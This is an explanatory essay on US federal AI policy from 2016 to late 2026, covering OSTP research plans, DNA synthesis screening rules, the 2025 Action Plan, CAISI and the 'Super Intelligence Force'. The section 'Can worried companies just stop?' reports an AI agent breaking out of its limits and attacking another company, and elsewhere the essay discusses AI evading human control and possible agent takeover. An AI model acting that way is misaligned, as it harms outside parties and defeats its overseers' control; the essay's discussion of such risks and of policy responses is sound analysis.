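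The reporting rule broke with OSTP's 2016 position, when the NSTC had only asked industry to keep government informed and had argued that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Concern about biased hiring software does not easily justify a duty to report models because of their size, since such software can run on a laptop. The duty makes sense only if the most capable models might pose dangers that smaller ones do not. The order treated extreme risks as a reason for a separate policy, though it did not depend on a belief in superintelligence.

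### Prabhakar on present and extreme risks

Prabhakar, who helped shape the order, put present harms ahead of extreme risks. In a late 2024 interview with MIT Technology Review, Prabhakar described sexual deepfakes and wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition as harms already happening. On biological weapons, Prabhakar said tests had found chatbots only marginally more useful to a would-be attacker than an ordinary web search. Prabhakar thought that people who had never considered what bad actors could already do tended to find chatbots more alarming than they should.

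Vought had asked regulators to make the same kind of comparison in 2020. It is a sensible way to judge an existing model but is little help in judging the next one, and the order set its threshold above the models of 2023 to catch later ones. Prabhakar's skepticism about chatbots was also compatible with guarding against biological attack, because a check on DNA orders helps whether the attacker learned from a chatbot, a search engine or a doctoral program in virology.

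### About ninety words on existential risk

The administration updated the AI research plan in May 2023, between the White House meeting and the voluntary commitments, but most of the groundwork was older. OSTP had asked for public comments in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, and received more than 60 responses. A majority discussed either ethics or safety, according to the Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023).

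The safety chapter now names "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", which it says might come about "through self-modifying AI or other means". *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) discussed software that rewrites itself in the corresponding chapter but did not use the phrase "existential risk" there. On a quick reading, the change looks large.

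However, the 2023 paragraph, at three sentences and about 90 words, is roughly as long as the two sentences from 2019. It also covers two other long-term risks: that society may come to depend on AI in ways nobody can predict, and that a system may learn to meet its numerical targets without doing the intended task. The passage also lost its own heading, "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", and became the last paragraph of a subsection called "Building Safe AI".

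More important, the later plan dropped the four requests for research on self-modifying systems and said only that the risks "are difficult to quantify currently and need additional research". A nearby sentence that called for safe "containment" of AI in the 2019 plan was changed to call for "monitoring". The new chapter does mention metrics for "goal alignment", and it asks for testing methods that keep up with larger models. But the 2019 plan, written under Trump, gave program managers more guidance on what loss-of-control research to fund.

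The drafters also dropped the forecast, made in 2016 and 2019, that general AI was decades away, but kept the goal of building it. CSET's *Recommendations to OSTP on the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic*, a submission from a Georgetown University think tank, had listed caution about research toward "general purpose" or "human-like" AI first among its 15 recommendations. The Executive Office of the President instead listed "scalable general-purpose AI systems" as a line of research, with attention to their fabrications, biases and security. It called GPT-4 an example of a system whose skills "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". The government now described general AI as a possible threat to human existence in one chapter and as a research goal in another, without the forecast of a long delay that had once made those two positions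 easy to reconcile.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. An attacker could try to order part of a dangerous virus the same way. Better AI might give more people the knowledge to attempt this, but they would still need the physical material, so checking orders can stop some of them.

Government had recommended such checks since 2010. They stayed voluntary until Biden's order turned them into a condition of federal funding, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), released on April 29, 2024, set out the terms. The Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains what a seller had to do:

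1. Check the identity of every customer.
2. Compare the order, in stretches of 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA), with the genetic sequences of pathogens and toxins that government already regulates.
3. If a stretch matches one of these best, and does not also occur in an unregulated organism, verify that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Warning signs include a home delivery address or a request to mislabel the package.
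4. Decide whether to refuse a suspicious order, and report it to the authorities, such as the FBI.

From October 2026, sellers were to check shorter stretches, of 50 nucleotides, and look for dangerous sequences split across several orders. Makers of benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, were to build screening into the machines.

OSTP had no power to require companies to screen. Instead, scientists with federal life sciences funding could buy only from sellers that followed the framework. A seller with no such customers could ignore it. Enforcement was also light, because sellers vouched for their own compliance in a statement that a responsible employee signed and renewed every year. OSTP said it would explore independent audits but did not require them. Matching against a list can also miss a new sequence that does the same harm as a listed one, and AI design tools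 might produce such sequences. OSTP planned to revisit the definition as the science improved.

OSTP gave researchers until April 26, 2025 to comply with its screening framework. On May 5, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He had already revoked the order on which it rested, but he now asked for stronger enforcement of screening and for ways to reach buyers who receive no federal money. OSTP missed the deadline by fifteen months, during which it was unclear what laboratories had to do.

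The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system. Sellers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening that NIST has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test the screeners by trying to get past them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The health department will publish a list of approved sellers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

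The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. Biosecurity experts quoted in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) welcomed it but named other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about short fragments bought from several sellers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the many older machines already in laboratories, and to ways of altering DNA that do not require ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for its new work. Only Congress can close the largest gap, the exclusion of privately funded laboratories. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter asking for a legal requirement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of companies that make DNA.

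*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the policy's momentum partly to bipartisan agreement on national security and partly to industry support. Careful sellers have a commercial reason to want a rule, because without one they bear costs that careless competitors avoid. This commercial interest helps explain why screening continued after the order that created it ended.

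### Too much attention to extremes, or too much regulation?

Some critics thought talk of extreme risk drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this case in March 2023, in reply to an open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. They wanted regulators to focus on exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies.

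Harris answered in London two days after Biden signed the order. When a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She refused to rank the two kinds of harm, and some of the administration's policy supported that position. In March 2024 the budget office told federal agencies to test AI that affects people's rights, monitor it for discrimination, and stop using it if they could not meet the new minimum standards by December. This made much of the Blueprint binding on the government. The 2023 research plan also has a whole chapter on ethics and social harms but only part of a paragraph on existential risk.

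The critics have a better case on private companies. Biden's order created a new reporting duty for developers of very large models, but no comparable duty for employers using biased hiring tools. Agencies were to apply existing law to such cases and issue guidance. The difference partly reflected the available legal powers, since the Defense Production Act is a national defense law and OSTP cannot write employment rules.

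Other critics thought the administration was regulating too much. In January 2023, two Republican House committee chairmen, Frank Lucas and James Comer, wrote to Prabhakar that the Blueprint conflicted with the voluntary risk guidance NIST was preparing and could confuse companies about federal policy. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, called the October order a "red tape wishlist" that would keep new competitors out of the market.

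On the first point, the administration replied in the research plan that the two documents were "complementary frameworks". On the second, it generally argued that the country had to manage AI's risks to seize its benefits. A better defense is that the order required no license to train or release a model, and that almost no start-up could reach its threshold in 2023. Confusion over the Blueprint did real harm, though probably not much, because the document had no legal force.

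The worry about the order was more reasonable as a prediction. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would have covered more companies every year unless Commerce raised it, and agencies do not always loosen rules in time. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule, so no one learned what the full system would have cost.

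## The second Trump administration: dominance in 2025, and risk again in 2026

On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, President Trump signed a much shorter replacement. Executive Order 14179 makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and undo any that hindered that policy. He also gave three advisers 180 days to write an action plan. One was Michael Kratsios, who had dismissed "imaginary beasts" in the first term and whom the Senate confirmed as OSTP's director in March. The others were the national security adviser and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI.

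While they were working, Vice President JD Vance set the tone at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, saying that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He did not dismiss every safety concern, but he suspected that large companies ask for safety rules because they keep smaller competitors out. The speech did not come from OSTP, but Kratsios later voiced similar suspicions.

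### What the Action Plan rejected and kept

The plan came out on July 23. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security (text in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). OSTP coordinates the work, but other agencies have to do most of it. At a September hearing, Kratsios told senators that the plan "isn't a policy document" but a set of recommended actions (transcript in Hendrix, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*, 2025).

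The first danger the plan identifies is regulation. It says that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI is too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It asks OSTP to find out from businesses and the public which federal rules are holding AI back, and OSTP began doing so that September. The plan also calls for agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI-related money, and for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years.

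The plan also addresses ideology, calling on NIST, the standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary AI risk framework. Under the plan, the government would buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". Kratsios defended the change to the framework at a House hearing in January 2026. He said that NIST should stick to the science of measurement and that political rhetoric "devalues and corrupts" its work (transcribed in Lima-Strong, 2026, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*).

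Although a standards agency needs a reputation for neutrality, someone still has to decide what counts as accurate when the government buys a model. That is hard to do without a view on misinformation. When Representative Valerie Foushee asked Kratsios how he determined what was true, he referred her to a budget office memo.

The meaning of "bias" had also changed. A typical example in OSTP's 2022 Blueprint was hiring software that marked down applicants for being women. The Action Plan uses the word for a chatbot's political bias and does not mention biased hiring software. Some protection survived inside government. Kratsios said an April 2025 budget office memo still told agencies to protect civil rights and mitigate unlawful discrimination when they use AI.

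Later in the text, the plan still acknowledges that the inner workings of the most capable models "are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It asks the Pentagon's research agency to lead a program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attack. The reason it gives is that the military cannot safely rely on systems whose behavior nobody can predict. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI want much the same work done.

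Near the end, America's AI Action Plan says that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Biden's order had named both dangers and a third, AI that evades human control. The plan treats this third danger as a subject for research but not for testing. Its three parts do not mention superintelligence or human extinction.

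The plan changed the government's response to AI's dangers more than it changed the list of dangers. Biden had required companies to report on their largest models. Under the plan, the government tests models "in partnership with" their developers, so testing depends on the developers' consent.

The plan is stricter on biosecurity than Biden's policy. It calls for enforcement of DNA screening at federally funded institutions, whereas Biden's framework let sellers attest to their own compliance. The November 2026 screening policy largely carried this out. The plan also calls for OSTP to help sellers share data about suspicious customers, because a buyer rejected by one company can otherwise try another.

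A promise in the plan is weak evidence that the work was done. The plan called for a new research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs. When Representative Suzanne Bonamici asked about it at a hearing six months later, Kratsios was "not familiar with that particular program". The Action Plan also promised a new AI research plan, led by OSTP, that would give priority to interpretability and control. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, his written testimony for the same hearing, Kratsios (2026) reported "tremendous progress" in all three of the Action Plan's areas. He praised the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, but did not mention the research plan.

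### From safety institute to standards center

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had co-chaired the House's AI task force, said at the January hearing that the two bodies performed "many of the same functions". But Kratsios called the change one of the administration's "important and big steps", and he gave several reasons for it over the two hearings.

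Kratsios distrusted the Biden administration's motives. He told senators that its officials had wanted "a small handful of large language model builders" that they could control through NIST's standards. He gave no evidence for this at the hearing. NIST's AI standards are voluntary, and Biden's order did not require a license to build a model.

Kratsios's scientific reason was better. He said people rush to decide what to test when nobody yet knows how to test well. A model that answers 80 percent of a set of virology questions correctly might be able to guide a beginner through laboratory work, or it might only be able to reproduce what is in textbooks. Officials can't learn much from a high or low score until someone has compared such scores with what people actually manage in a laboratory. Kratsios wanted NIST to do this groundwork first, so that any agency or industry could then run its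 own tests. But testers learn a good deal about how to test by testing, and companies will not hold back new models until the science is finished.

In January Kratsios added that there was "an unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a few frontier models. He said that most organizations will use smaller models adapted to fields such as finance, health or agriculture, and that NIST should therefore give them a way to measure those models. He is probably right about which models most organizations will use, but the largest risks need not come from those models. A faulty diagnostic model harms patients at the hospitals that use it, whereas a single malicious user with a model that can find flaws in widely used software could do damage wherever that software runs. Kratsios was also playing down work that his own Action Plan assigns to CAISI, which is to lead the testing of frontier models for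 national security risks.

He was also asking a lot of NIST as it shrank. Representative Haley Stevens said that the 2026 budget cut NIST by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory program. Kratsios said he did not know about particular firings at NIST, and that the administration had kept its proposed funding for AI research steady.

### "Hypothetical harms"

At the same hearing, Representative George Whitesides asked Kratsios about recursive self-improvement and said it was "probably irresponsible not to have a plan". Kratsios answered that government should fund researchers working on the problem, but that regulating "hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way" could do more harm than good.

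This is close to the NSTC's position in 2016, but the NSTC had relied on a forecast that general AI was far off, while Kratsios gave no date and relied on the lack of proof. Requiring proof first is reasonable for most products, because regulators can act after the first injuries, but it is a poor standard for a harm that might be very large the first time it happens. Representative Don Beyer made a similar point when he told Kratsios that "what's theoretical today could be real tomorrow".

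The administration's own legislative effort targeted state regulation of AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked Kratsios and Sacks to draft a national law that would override many of them. Kratsios argued that fifty sets of rules favor the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers. The order exempted some kinds of state law from the proposal, including child safety laws. The White House issued its framework for the legislation in March 2026.

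By summer the government was acting on frontier models directly. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) discusses the order on advanced AI that Trump signed on June 2. On June 12 an export order took two of Anthropic's models offline. Biden's "onerous" order had never taken a model off the market. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), the two models were among the most capable in the country and were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Export controls normally limit what foreigners can get, but this time American customers lost access too.

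### Can worried companies just stop?

In July an OpenAI agent broke out of its limits and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in September that the attack had convinced him the industry needed to slow down. He feared that swarms of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months and called for stronger government oversight. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

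Sacks replied that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, September 14, 2026). Kratsios made the same argument on *Fox News Sunday* six days later, saying that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop building it without being forced to. He added that the government already had enough tools for such problems and had used them before. Kratsios's remarks come from *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report.

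The argument has some force. A company that warns of disaster within a year but keeps building AI owes people an explanation. If the explanation is that it wants rules that would also burden its rivals, officials have reason to be suspicious.

But competition is another explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four equally matched companies each add one percentage point a year to the chance of a disaster. A company that stops alone cuts the added risk from four points a year to three and gives up its income. Its customers will probably move to the other three, which then have more money to build faster. If all four stop, the added risk falls to zero. Each company could therefore sincerely want everyone to stop and still have good reason not to go first. They could try to agree to stop together, but a pact between competitors to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so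 they might well need the federal government's permission.

The administration accepts this reasoning for countries, saying that America must not slow down because China would take the lead. By the same logic, it seems unlikely to be enough for one company to stop while its rivals continue.

Kratsios's remedy also depends on the company being worried. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by pausing its own work. Someone has to deal with a developer that is wrongly confident, and Kratsios's answer was to use the tools government already has. The June export order suggests that those tools can be powerful but are blunt.

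### Would regulation give China the lead?

The administration's main argument against new rules is that they would make America lose its lead in AI. Kratsios testified that the country was comfortably ahead in 2020 and that by 2024 the gap "had begun to close significantly". He points to Europe as evidence that a single law for all of AI reduces innovation, and he still prefers separate rules for each industry. He also fears that if America does not write the world's standards, China will, as it tried to do with 5G telephone networks.

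Clumsy rules are a real danger, but Biden's probably had little to do with the gap closing between 2020 and 2024. His order came only in late 2023, and the 2022 Blueprint did not bind any company.

The administration was also less strict with China than this argument implies. In January 2026 it allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 there, a powerful chip though not the best, up to half the volume sold to American customers. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, asked whether the H200 could help design nuclear or biological weapons. Kratsios answered that China already had chips that could do such work, the same kind of comparison Vought and Prabhakar had recommended. Foster replied that "more is better," meaning that a country with some capable chips can still do more with extra ones.

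By autumn the administration was treating China as a possible partner too. Kratsios said on Fox that talks with Beijing should aim to avoid shared risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a joint warning system for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The proposal is consistent with opposing regulation, since a warning system would not restrict research. But it implies that some AI accidents could be serious enough for rivals to need to tell each other about them.

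### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 19 Trump said he would do nothing to stifle AI's progress, and in the same announcement promised an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI gets out of control. Six days later, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) wrote that the White House and its allies were "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. She saw a contrast even between Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and China's leader, Xi Jinping.

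Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the end of September or soon after. On October 4 he announced the group under a new name, the "Super Intelligence Force," as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. CAISI soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By late October the menu on the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) page listed "Lead the World in SI" first among the president's top priorities. The White House now wanted to lead in superintelligence, which the NSTC had treated as a remote fear in 2016, though leading the world had been the aim all along.

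There was a more substantial change on October 15, when the White House's AI task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. It commissioned a report on AI risk from PCAST, the president's panel of outside science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use applications", meaning technology that can serve both peaceful and hostile ends;
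- "model control and accountability".

These are roughly the dangers that Biden named in 2023, including the one that the Action Plan had left off its list of things to test for. They do not include jobs or discrimination. In January, Kratsios had spoken of "hypothetical harms"; by October, the president's own advisers had the task of reporting on them.

The task force has 120 days, which run out around February 12, 2027. The PCAST report can inform the task force's conclusions only if it arrives before then.

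### Who keeps watch, and for whom?

Critics of this arrangement can point out that nothing in it is permanent. Obernolte told Kratsios in January that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new body for work that needs continuity, and asked whether Congress should write CAISI into law. Kratsios called the center very important but did not answer directly. Ten months later the center had been renamed again. Rasser made a related complaint about the June shutdown, saying the country needs an option between doing nothing and switching a model off.

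The administration can reply that voluntary measures are enough for ordinary times. Its accord with AI companies can be changed faster than a statute, and the companies know their systems best. Existing regulators provide the standing process, each for its own industry, and a temporary task force can fill the gaps while the technology changes every few months.

This works for a model sold for a known use, but less well for an agent that attacks another company, because it may not fall under any industry regulator. A voluntary accord also lasts only as long as the companies want it to. If one of them withdraws, the government again faces the choice Rasser described.

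The other criticism concerns independence. Officials at CAISSI "recently were asked to informally report to an office of the White House", according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8. The story describes the center as an independent division of the Commerce Department. The PCAST report's independence is also open to doubt. Trump appointed the panel's members, and Kratsios, who had warned against regulating unproven harms, co-chairs it as OSTP's director.

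An informal channel between the White House and the center may be innocent. The Commerce Department answers to the president anyway, and in an emergency the White House would want to hear from the people who test the models without waiting for a memo to pass through the department. But the White House also wants American AI to dominate the world, so it has a motive to prefer reassuring results. If it asked the center to soften a finding, an informal channel might leave no record of the request. A written rule on who receives test results, and when, would give the White House the same speed and let outsiders check that nobody had altered them.
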